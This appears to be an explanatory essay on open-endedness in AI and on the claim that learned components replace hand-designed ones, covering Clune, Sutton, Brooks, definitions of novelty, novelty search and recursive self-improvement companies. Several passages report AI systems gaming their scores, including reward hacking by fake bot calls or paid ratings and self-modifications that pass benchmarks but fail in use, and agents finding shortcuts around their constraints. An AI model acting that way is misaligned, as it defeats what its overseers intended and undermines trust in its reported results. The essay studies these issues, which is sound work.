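# Open-endedness in AI research and the replacement of hand-designed systems with learned ones

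## What open-endedness and learned components are

An open-ended process keeps producing new things without reaching a final result. Biological evolution is open-ended, but most computer programs are not. Suppose an engineer writes a program to find the fastest gait for a simulated two-legged robot. The program tries gaits, keeps the faster ones and, after some hours or days, stops at a gait that no further change improves. Evolution on Earth has run for about four billion years without reaching such a point, and has produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and the human brain. Human technology is also open-ended, since each invention makes others possible and no last invention is in sight. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, likened evolution to a single run of a single algorithm and pointed out that nobody had managed to program anything comparable.

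Researchers in open-endedness try to write programs with this property. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical definition of an open-ended system as one that keeps producing artifacts that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. An artifact can be a program, a robot behaviour, a training task or a research result. Whether a system qualifies depends on the observer. The paper gives the example of a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in them, but a human engineering student would find them new and instructive.

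Many people in the field also expect learned components to replace hand-designed ones in AI systems. A component is hand-designed if people chose its form, and learned if training or automated search found it. In an email filter, a list of suspicious words that a programmer typed in is hand-designed, while word weights that a program worked out from a million labelled messages are learned. The components of an AI system include its architecture (the arrangement of its artificial neurons and their connections), its learning rule, the data or tasks it learns from, the surrounding code, the tests that measure it, and the research process that led to all of these. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who works on evolutionary algorithms, argued in 2019 that machines would in time find better versions of the hand-designed components. He used the name "AI-generating algorithm" for an algorithm that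 would itself learn how to produce general AI.

### Basic concepts

A machine can determine a component's form in two ways, training and search. In training, a program runs a model on many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to reduce the error. A network trained on thousands of labelled photographs of cats and dogs learns to tell them apart, although nobody wrote down what a cat looks like. In search, a program generates candidates, scores them, keeps some and builds new candidates from those. A small search might try five hundred leg lengths for a walking robot and keep those that carry it furthest. Training usually depends on calculating how a slight change in each weight would alter the error. Search needs only a score for each candidate, so it also works on things like lines of code, but it often takes many more trials.

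Both need an evaluator, the test, score or judge that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. For the walking robot, it might be the distance covered in ten seconds. A tall robot that topples forward could do well on that measure without taking a step. This is called reward hacking, when the score goes up but what its designers wanted does not happen. Richard Socher, chief executive of the start-up Recursive, gave a business example on stage in December 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). An AI system told to raise a company's customer-satisfaction score finds that the quickest way is to build a million bots that phone the hotline and give a rating of five out of five. When it is told that the customers must be real, it hands out a $1,000 gift certificate for every call.

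A held-out test guards against a different weakness, which is that a system may do well only on what it has practised. It uses tasks or data that played no part in producing or selecting the system. Google DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, showed its growing range of skills on environments outside its training set. A held-out test does not fix a bad evaluator, though, because if distance is the wrong measure of walking, it is also wrong on unfamiliar terrain.

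AdA is also an example of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, in which an outer process adjusts how an inner process learns. The outer process was the long training run across many tasks, and the inner process takes place inside a single unfamiliar task. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), a report of a talk by Edward Hughes, describes a task in which the agent must produce a black cube by combining objects under rules it cannot see. The agent stumbles on its first attempt, then works out what the combinations do and solves the task efficiently on later attempts.

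A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that it can serve many purposes. A large language model, for example, can translate a letter, summarize a contract and write a program. By itself, such a model only turns an input into an output. The code around it that supplies tools, memory and a procedure is called the scaffold or, in some papers, the harness. Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for laboratory science, describes its work on harnesses in *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026). Joel Simon is designing harnesses there that might keep track of the ideas a language model has already suggested and ask it for ideas that diverge from them.

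That running list is a simple archive, the store of earlier artifacts that an open-ended search keeps and builds on. Thomas Sheppard, a colleague of Simon's, explains this using restaurants. An ordinary optimizer asked for the best restaurant in San Francisco returns the one with the highest reviews. A quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for both variety and merit, returns the highest-rated restaurant at each price in each neighbourhood. Most of these are worse than the single winner, but they are kept because some may be stepping stones, artifacts that later make a better one reachable. Kenneth Stanley, who leads the team at Lila, came across an example on Picbreeder, a website he and his students built in 2007, where visitors choose an image they like and the software produces mutated descendants of it. Stanley picked what looked like an alien face, and several generations later its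 descendant was a racing car. A search that scored every image by its likeness to a car would probably have discarded the face.

### From artificial life to AI companies

The phrase "open-ended evolution" comes from artificial life, the field that studies living systems by building lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, trace it to work by Lindgren in 1991 and by the ecologist Thomas Ray. In the early 1990s Ray built Tierra, a simulation whose organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate, and compete for processor time and memory. Some came to reproduce by stealing processor time from others. Researchers saw early variety in Tierra and its successor Avida, followed by a standstill once the organisms had used up what a simple environment offered. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial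 Evolution*, later examined a Tierra run of six billion instructions in which organisms grew from 80 instructions to 526 without becoming more complex, though Standish acknowledged that the run was not especially long.

Deciding whether a system had succeeded proved nearly as hard as building one. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed "activity statistics" to measure how open-ended a simulated world was, and a world called Geb later passed the strictest version of the test. Stanley and colleagues were not convinced, because anyone watching could tell that these worlds fell far short of nature. Definitions of open-endedness also differ. Some that Soros and colleagues collect require endless new forms, while others require an indefinite rise in complexity, and a system can easily satisfy the first kind. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) discuss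 a model by Hintze that keeps generating different entities which are statistically much the same. Their own list of the kinds of open-ended evolution refers to "interesting" new entities, but they call the word vague and subjective and treat how to replace it with something more precise as an open question. They also dropped the restriction to evolution, since patents and web services show ongoing novelty too. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), published two years after the proposal by Hughes and colleagues, says the literature still lacks a rigorous definition and offers one of its own.

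The move into machine learning began with novelty search, an algorithm by Lehman and Stanley that needed no simulated world. It ignores the goal and favours the candidates that behave least like earlier ones. Starting from two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced walkers that were on average significantly better than those from a search that rewarded walking. The 2017 essay by Stanley, Lehman and Soros reported this success and explained its limit. A robot has only so many sensible ways to walk and a maze only so many places to go, so such a search stops finding anything interesting within days. Evolution in nature does not run into this limit because its solutions create new problems. Trees were one way of surviving, and their existence made the giraffe's way of surviving possible. POET, a 2019 program, followed this reasoning by generating new environments together with agents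 that learn to cope with them.

Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London, led Google DeepMind's open-endedness team from May 2022, according to Rocktäschel's *Curriculum Vitae*, and Roberta Raileanu has led it since October 2025, according to Raileanu's CV (2026). Hughes and colleagues, all then at DeepMind, argued in a 2024 paper that foundation models and open-ended search each supply what the other lacks. Models learn from a fixed stock of data, and more of the same data will not make them discover things. A search for novelty alone cannot pick out the novelties that matter to people. A language model has learned much of this from human writing, and it can also produce plausible variations on an existing program or idea, so it can handle both mutation and selection. Still, according to the same paper, even AdA, with its billions of tasks, began to run short of novelty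 after about a month of training.

Companies devoted to this agenda appeared in 2026, and several of them aim at recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system improves the process that produces its own next version. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. Recursive, whose founders include Socher, Rocktäschel and Clune, predicted in its launch statement that the fastest route to superintelligence will be AI that "recursively improves itself, and does so via open-ended algorithms" (quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*). The company plans to automate AI research first and other sciences later. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence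 emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported that it was valued at $4.65 billion and had fewer than 30 staff. Recursive has since published results on research benchmarks.

Hughes founded Inherent with Louis Kirsch, Tantum Collins and Kaloyan Aleksiev, and the company raised $50 million. It is building a system named Faraday to find out which scientific questions are worth asking, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI*. Rosenberg, a partner at a firm that invested in Inherent, writes in *The Race for Recursive Self-Improvement* that Faraday reads papers, attends team meetings, runs experiments and helps with recruitment, because the founders want to redesign the whole laboratory around it.

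Sakana AI, in Tokyo, set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement that builds on two years of its own projects. The company's launch announcement, *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that it has seen self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in use, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. In September 2026 the company started a separate group to look for new approaches to AI, because the next breakthrough may also come from elsewhere (Sakana AI, 2026). Unlike the other three, Stanley's nine-person team at Lila Sciences applies open-ended search to materials and medicines. Clune says that Recursive applies the same ideas to self-improving AI and Lila to the physical sciences. Most of these descriptions come from the companies or their backers, so they are better evidence of what the founders intend than of what they have achieved.

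### Three separate claims

Recursive's public statements combine three claims. The company's profile on the World Economic Forum's *Recursive Superintelligence* page describes a trend of learned systems steadily replacing hand-designed ones, and extends it to AI that takes on its own research. The launch statement adds that open-ended algorithms will drive the process. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, makes a similar connection when it discusses open-ended systems that also improve how they produce novelty. Each claim could be true even if the other two were false, and different evidence bears on each.

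The claim that open-ended search is a good way to discover things is about method. It holds if such a search, on the same computing budget, finds better or more useful things than a search aimed directly at the goal. The walking robots are evidence of this kind, from one small domain. The things discovered need not be parts of AI systems. Lila's projects, for example, include mRNA therapeutics and quantum dots, which are crystals for electronics. The search doesn't have to consist of learned components either. Researchers decided by hand how novelty search should measure the difference between two gaits, and on Picbreeder a person does all the selecting.

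Learned parts could beat hand-designed ones without any open-ended search. The email filter, for example, is trained against one fixed score and is then finished. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) uses "closed-ended" for this kind of intelligence, in which people decide the task, vocabulary, objective and means of checking beforehand. Much successful machine learning fits that description. The relevant comparison is between a learned part and the best hand-designed one, on held-out tests and with comparable resources. The result may well differ between an architecture and a learning rule, so a win for one learned part is weak evidence that another will win.

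The claim that AI can now automate AI research concerns what present systems can do, and some who hold it make no use of the other two claims. Discovery Loop, the company of the former Google researchers Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, intends to automate machine learning experiments first and then any learning loop "with measurable outcomes", which is close to the opposite of a search without a fixed goal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hands a growing share of its development work to AI and bases its case on internal data and public benchmarks; its *When AI builds itself* says that no system can yet design its own successor unaided. Even a single system can automate research with or without open-endedness. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates research ideas, runs the experiments and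 writes the papers. It can work in a focused mode, starting from code templates that people supply, or in an open-ended mode without them. A system could also do all the labour of research more cheaply than people do, yet produce components no better than those of human engineers.

Proponents join the claims by arguing that if learned parts outperform hand-designed ones in the long run, and the research process is one more part, then machines should eventually learn to do research better than people do. Because nobody can specify in advance how to score a good discovery, the search for one has to be open-ended. The doubtful step is treating research as one more part. Research includes deciding what counts as an improvement, and a machine that takes over this decision has no outside evaluator to correct it. Recursive has not handed over this decision. "We define the rewards, we define the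 environments", Socher said of the company's self-improvement experiments in December 2026, and offered this as a reason to think them under control.

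## The argument that learned components replace hand-designed ones

### Two routes to general AI

Clune (2019) argued in *AI-GAs* for letting machines design AI, and began by describing how people design it. Most researchers who hoped to reach general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as people, were following what he called the manual path. Researchers on this path first discover the building blocks that intelligence might require, and then somebody has to assemble them into one machine.

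Most machine learning papers add or refine a single block, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image so that a network that can detect an ear in one corner can detect it anywhere. Clune listed nearly sixty blocks, called the list very partial, and asked how many more had yet to be invented. Assembling the blocks would be even harder, because a block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and an engineer would struggle to find the fault in a machine made of hundreds of interacting networks. The successful attempts that Clune knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks. Research teams were also small and published a few papers a year, whereas assembly might take an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme.

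Clune gave two reasons to think that an algorithm could do this work instead. One was the history of machine learning, and his clearest example was computer vision. Programmers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand, which did not work well. They then wrote only the feature detectors, the parts that turn raw pixels into a useful description, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. These detectors included HOG, which counts how many edges run in each direction within each small patch of an image, and SIFT, which describes distinctive points in a way that still works when the image is resized or rotated. From about 2012 there was enough data and computing power to train entire networks on raw pixels. These networks learned their own features and performed better, and the same method could learn suitable features for many tasks. Clune saw the same sequence in speech recognition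 and translation, and the start of it in the design of AI systems, where programs were beginning to search for network architectures. He expected it to continue until algorithms had learned every block on his list.

Clune's other reason was evolution, which he called the only approach that is certain to work, because it already has. A simple process of copying, variation and selection led from the first replicators to the human mind, so an algorithm can generate general intelligence. Running such an algorithm may still be impractical. Natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and Clune could only predict that researchers would find ways to reduce the amount by orders of magnitude. Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show how likely that success was, because any creature able to ask the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence.

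Clune's plan has three pillars: learning a network's architecture, learning the algorithm that trains it, and generating the environments it trains in, including the rewards that define success there. A slow and wasteful outer process would adjust all three to produce a learner that picks up new tasks from a few examples, much as evolution produced brains. By 2019, researchers had studied architectures and learning algorithms for decades. Clune thought environments would be the hardest pillar, and his group had only just taken a first step with POET. He doubted that a test of intelligence could guide the search for good environments. If someone bred bacteria for their scores on IQ tests, he argued, using an example from Stanley and Lehman, none would score a point for a very long time. He preferred an open-ended search that keeps generating new challenges and agents able to meet them.

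He thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual path to arrive first, but with "high uncertainty". The manual path needs less computing power, and he expected it to produce the better systems in the near to middle term, just as HOG and SIFT had produced the better vision systems before 2012. Even a 1 to 5 per cent chance of arriving first would, in his view, justify a matching share of research money. He acknowledged that his own route was "not free of building blocks" either, since researchers might have to supply the types of neuron or the rules by which agents move between environments. He guessed that these would be fewer and easier to find than the ones the manual path requires.

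One of the hedges makes the prediction harder to test because both sides could claim the same success. If people on the manual path found that a few simple principles were enough for a machine to learn everything else, Clune would count the result as vindicating AI-generating algorithms.

### The bitter lesson

A few months before Clune's essay appeared, Richard Sutton, known for his work on learning by trial and error, published a much shorter one, which Clune cited in support. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computation win by a large margin in the long run, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first and satisfies them, but progress levels off, and a method based on search or learning then overtakes their program by using far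 more computing power.

In Sutton's first example, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton's last example was computer vision, where he too cited SIFT.

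The chess program shows how Sutton's argument differs from Clune's. Engineers wrote its search procedure, and Sutton says that learning did not play a big role. The program searched for good moves, not for a better chess program. As Sutton says, computation beat chess knowledge in the match, but no learned component replaced a hand-designed one.

Sutton and Clune also differ on how much people should design. Sutton wants researchers to stop building in their ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Clune wants machines to find the meta-methods as well. If a person invented a better general-purpose network that made good use of more computing power, the invention would be consistent with Sutton's lesson, but Clune would see it as another hand-designed component that a machine should eventually improve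 on.

### From "learned" to "AI-driven"

Clune wrote in 2019 that "hand-designed solutions eventually are replaced by more effective, learned solutions", using "learned" to cover both training and automated search. His later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, use "outperformed" instead of "replaced". This is a different claim, because engineers may keep a weaker part that is cheaper or easier to understand.

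Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, repeated the 2019 sentence almost word for word and applied it to the scaffolds of language-model agents. Their program prompts GPT-4 with an archive of earlier agents to write a new one, scores it on sample questions and adds it to the archive. They call the results "learned agents". The name is partly justified, because the loop of trial and scoring is a form of automated search. But the proposals come from a model that learned from programs people wrote, and no training process fits the agents' code to data the way training fits the features of a vision network.

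By 2026, Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, was stating the argument without the word "learned". Its website describes a trend in which "hand-designed methods are replaced by AI-driven processes" as computing power and data increase, and its World Economic Forum profile uses the phrase "machine learning–driven approaches". The term "AI-driven processes" also covers a language model that writes a piece of software once, on request, with no search or training for the task.

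If a language model wrote a better version of HOG than any engineer had, a machine would have replaced a human designer, but the new detector would still be a fixed recipe of the kind that learned features replaced after 2012. The history of vision is evidence that fitting features to data works better than writing them down, but it has little bearing on whether people or machines write better ones. The 2026 claim may well be true, but the evidence for it has to come from recent work with language models.

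### Testing the argument as an induction

Clune argues by induction from history that because learned components replaced hand-designed ones in several past cases, they will do so in the remaining ones. The argument's strength depends on how he chose the cases, and proponents mostly list successes. Hu and colleagues name five: learned vision features, architecture search, machine-discovered loss functions, automatically generated training environments for robots, and The AI Scientist. Clune is an author of the last two. The AI Scientist shows that a machine can carry out the steps of research, but it doesn't show a learned component outperforming a hand-designed one. Nobody on either side has counted the failed attempts or the hand-designed components still in use.

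Some hand work was also automated without learning. Researchers once had to use calculus to derive how a change in each weight would affect the error, separately for each family of models. Programs such as Theano automated this by applying rules of calculus that people had written into them. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* credits this automation with helping to set off the deep learning revolution.

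The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so a hand-designed part that still leads today doesn't refute the prediction. The remaining components also differ from vision features. In 2012 researchers had large sets of labelled images and could count a network's mistakes. Training environments have no such count, and Clune wrote that he did not know how to reward a program for generating good ones.

Many of the successes are learned components inside hand-designed systems. Sutton concedes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which people designed. Hu and colleagues gave their program a framework of up to 100 lines of code and, in the main experiments, five human-designed agents to start from. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured how much the hand-designed part can matter in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites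 programs to improve a score. On one problem in mathematical analysis, these systems had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Most of the improvement therefore came from people restating the problem.

The strongest historical evidence against the induction is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which people designed in 2017. It compares the words of a passage with one another directly, whereas the LSTM, the previous standard design, reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computing each advance saved. A new method has a tenfold "compute-equivalent gain" if it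 matches the old method's performance with a tenth of the computing. The researchers trained small models of both designs, fitted curves to the results and extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better division of computing between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, such as normalization and mixtures of specialized subnetworks | 2.6-fold |
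| All together | about 3,360-fold |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total and the division of computing for most of the rest, both of which people devised. The exact figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the slope of a curve grows when the curve is extended so far. In an earlier statistical analysis of results from 230 published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) credited the Transformer with only about 20 per cent of the gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress, which is still a large contribution from a single human design.

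Neither study included an architecture designed by a machine, so they can't show whether a search would have found something as good. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Sutton would predict that a general design's advantage grows with computing power, but this result doesn't support Clune's extension of the trend to architectures. The growing advantage is also a problem for automated search, because a program that tests its candidates on small models to save money may discard the one that would have been best at full size.

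### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week. His *A Better Lesson* argued that the famous successes of learning had moved human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it. People designed convolution so that networks would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. People also choose the architecture and training regime for each problem, and collect and label the data. Brooks described a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could fix this by building in a way to recognize colours under different lighting, or by assembling a much bigger training set that teaches it. Brooks regarded both as putting human knowledge into the system, and called counting only the first "sleight of hand".

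He also objected to the amount of data, money and power that learning requires. A network needs millions of examples to learn what a child can learn from a handful. Only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. His own lesson was that researchers should count everything that goes into a solution, including all the human effort.

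One commenter on Brooks's site replied that both men were right. Learned filters had beaten SIFT and HOG, but researchers still had to find ways to build in constraints that rule out wrong answers without ruling out correct ones, and the best systems would always combine learning with such constraints. Another commenter thought it was unfair to compare power consumption, because people take about 10,000 hours to master a skill, while a network trains in hours or days. The reply was that becoming an expert takes 10,000 hours, but children pick up ordinary concepts in seconds.

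Later evidence partly supports Sutton. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference, which found strong adherence to Sutton's principles, and a study of reinforcement learning in which general methods for stabilizing training beat methods specific to that field. The reinforcement learning study is the better evidence because it compared performance, while the review showed what researchers adopted. Brooks had warned that progress in chips was slowing, but the computing budgets of notable models still grew about fourfold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. That growth does not answer his complaint about the cost.

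Clune's essay contains the most direct answer to Brooks, although it does not mention him. Clune agrees that the human work moves. When researchers let a machine learn the learning algorithm, he writes, their own job becomes designing environments. He asks why they should not automate that too, and his three pillars are a plan to keep automating the human work as it moves. Moving work can also reduce it, since building convolution into a network once spares engineers from writing new features for every task. The remaining dispute is whether the part left to people keeps shrinking, and Clune only hypothesized that it would.

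Brooks still held this view in 2025, when his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* disputed the idea that robots can learn to use their hands by watching videos of people. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), he argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded because engineers had built a suitable front end to structure the data. He says no comparable front end exists for touch, which videos don't record.

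### What a fair test requires

Socher said in July 2026 that Recursive's research system "can outperform years of human optimization" (Amazon, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, 2026). Judging this claim requires knowing which human design the system beat, how much computing each side used, what the search cost, and whether the advantage held on new tasks.

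A learned component should be compared with the best available human design, tuned just as carefully. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training method, was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a study with well-chosen settings found only a small gap. The choice of baseline can even determine whether a comparison shows any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers built from specialized subnetworks. Their efficiency advantage over the older LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold throughout.

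A simple baseline can be strong. Gideoni and colleagues compared programs that design scaffolds for competition mathematics. On the test problems, every automatically designed scaffold did worse than one written by people, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

Giving each method the same computing budget matters just as much. The same researchers allowed each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. One method was ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system with dozens of settings. Another asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A third, which also showed the model some earlier programs that had run without errors, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so small differences mean little, but its added complexity brought no clear advantage.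 *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a similar system with published figures for its rivals and notes that unequal budgets may have affected the result.

Hints can distort a comparison, just as differences in spending can. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs when its prompt was full of expert advice on the problem, but in only one of three runs with a plain prompt.

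A full comparison would also include the computing used by the search. If a search uses 1,000 hours of computing to find a design that saves 50 hours per training run, it takes twenty runs to recover that time. A company that trains thousands of models will gain from the search, but a university group may not. The comparison would also include the salaries and failed experiments that went into the hand-designed rival. The combined savings from separate improvements can be established only by testing them together. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the efficiency gains from individual changes and got 21.7-fold, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

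Finally, the winning design has to be tested on problems that were not used to select it. If a hundred equally good scaffolds are scored on a short test, some will do well by luck, and a search that picks the top scorer will pick one of these. Gideoni and colleagues found that the automatically designed scaffolds did much worse on the test problems than on those used to select them. Even on the selection problems, their scores fell when the researchers repeated the measurement ten times instead of three. Hu and colleagues guarded against this in their logic puzzle experiment by using 20 puzzles to guide the search and another 60 for the test, and by running every agent five times on each set. They also tested agents that the search had found using mathematics questions on reading comprehension, where a lucky fit to the original questions would not help.

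## How an open-ended search keeps producing new things

Researchers need a fixed problem and a score to test a learned component fairly, but an open-ended search has no fixed problem. They need another way to tell whether the search is still producing new things or has begun to repeat itself. Hughes and colleagues proposed judging a system by how well an observer can predict what it will produce next.

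### A definition based on prediction

Suppose a system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and a loss function ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. E stands for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

```
Novelty:       for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with
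               E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability:  for every T and all t < t′ < T,
               E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]
```

For novelty, the observer stops watching at time t and predicts artifacts further and further ahead. There must always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that watching for longer reduces the observer's error in predicting the same artifact. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, adopts both conditions.

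A television showing random noise is learnable but fails the novelty condition. Suppose each pixel has a 70 per cent chance of being white, and the observer starts by assuming 50 per cent. The average error is 1 bit per pixel at first and falls towards 0.88 as the observer learns the true proportion. But for an observer who stops watching, frame 1,000,000 is exactly as hard to predict as frame 1,000. If someone keeps switching the set to a random channel, each with its own kind of noise, it fails the learnability condition. Every switch may surprise the observer, but the channels are unrelated, so watching a hundred of them doesn't help in predicting the next.

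A solved game also stops producing anything new. Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose a program learns it by playing against itself, and an observer who knows perfect play predicts how each new version will do against a perfect opponent. Early versions sometimes lose, but once the program has mastered the game, every version draws and none can surprise the observer. Hughes and colleagues make this point about Go, arguing that an oracle who knew the best possible strategy would find nothing new in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the game.

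Some dull systems meet both conditions and are therefore open-ended by this definition. One example is a counter that moves one step right when a coin lands heads and one step left when it lands tails. The best prediction of its later position is its present one, and the average squared error equals the number of tosses in between, T − t. After 10 tosses, the error is 10 for toss 20 and 90 for toss 100, so later positions are always harder to predict. If the observer waits until toss 50, the error for toss 100 falls from 90 to 50.

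Hughes and colleagues use the loss function to represent what the observer wants to learn about. Someone who doesn't care where the counter is would choose a different loss function. The only other requirement is that the observer choose it in advance, without knowing the system. The formulas can't distinguish worthwhile novelty from other novelty until the observer has made that choice.

Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy raise a related objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. An agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything, so they measure useful information instead. They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose payouts it doesn't know. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward is the least information about the machines that an agent needs to earn that much on average:

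```
B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) over all choices A
       with expected reward of at least ρ
```

θ stands for the unknown facts about the slot machines, A for the agent's choice, and I(θ; A) for how much the choice reflects those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time. An environment with eight slot machines is not open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify the best one. Infinitely many unrelated machines don't make it open-ended either, because the bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

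Zhu and Van Roy constructed an environment that does meet the definition of open-endedness. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that is usually negative, so only about one in six is worth turning on. The agent picks a finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. There is always another useful switch, and the agent needs more information to find it. They proved that a modified version of a standard algorithm never stops learning in this environment, whereas the standard version fails because it tries to turn on infinitely many switches at once. The proof concerns a very artificial environment. The definition also requires a reward, so it can't be applied to a site like Picbreeder, which has no score.

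### The observer and the time horizon

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, kept finding moves that professionals would rarely have played, and professionals improved by studying them, so for these players it counts as open-ended. The system would stop being learnable for an average player, who could not work out what to learn from the later versions. Even a search that is novel and learnable to professionals can miss important strategies. Researchers later found strategies that beat programs of this kind and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

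Whether a system is open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for any τ. AdA, which ran short of novelty after about a month, is finitely open-ended. Hughes and colleagues expect the same of POET, because its agents will eventually be able to cross every terrain its settings can describe. The observer's memory can also set the limit. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles learns from each one until their memory fills up. After that, they start to forget earlier articles, and having read more no longer helps. For example, the article on the chain rule becomes harder once they forget what a derivative is.

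Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model is not open-ended, because an observer who had modelled its training data would eventually find nothing new in its output. It may still look open-ended to someone who asks it about a wide range of subjects. They acknowledge that regular retraining and the text users supply weaken this argument. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) instead places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with models that have a memory in between.

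Researchers can measure open-endedness once they have chosen an observer, for instance by asking people to predict a system's next artifacts. Hughes and colleagues suggest this method, but they classify AlphaGo, AdA and POET by reasoning from published results. They acknowledge that their learnability condition is strict, because the prediction error must fall with every additional artifact, and suggest a looser version that allows occasional rises.

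### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

Novelty search, the algorithm that ignores its goal, needs a way to compare behaviours. Researchers choose a descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarizes what a candidate did. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, described a robot in a maze by the place where it ended up. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current candidates and those in the archive:

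```
novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]
```

The most novel candidates become the parents of the next ones, and any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters an archive. Without it, the search could return to areas it had already explored and count them as new.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on mazes with dead ends that come close to the goal. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. One search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, and another rewarded them for finishing where few had finished before. The two searches were otherwise the same, including how they mutated the networks. A third version selected parents at random.

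| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by rewarding closeness to the goal | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

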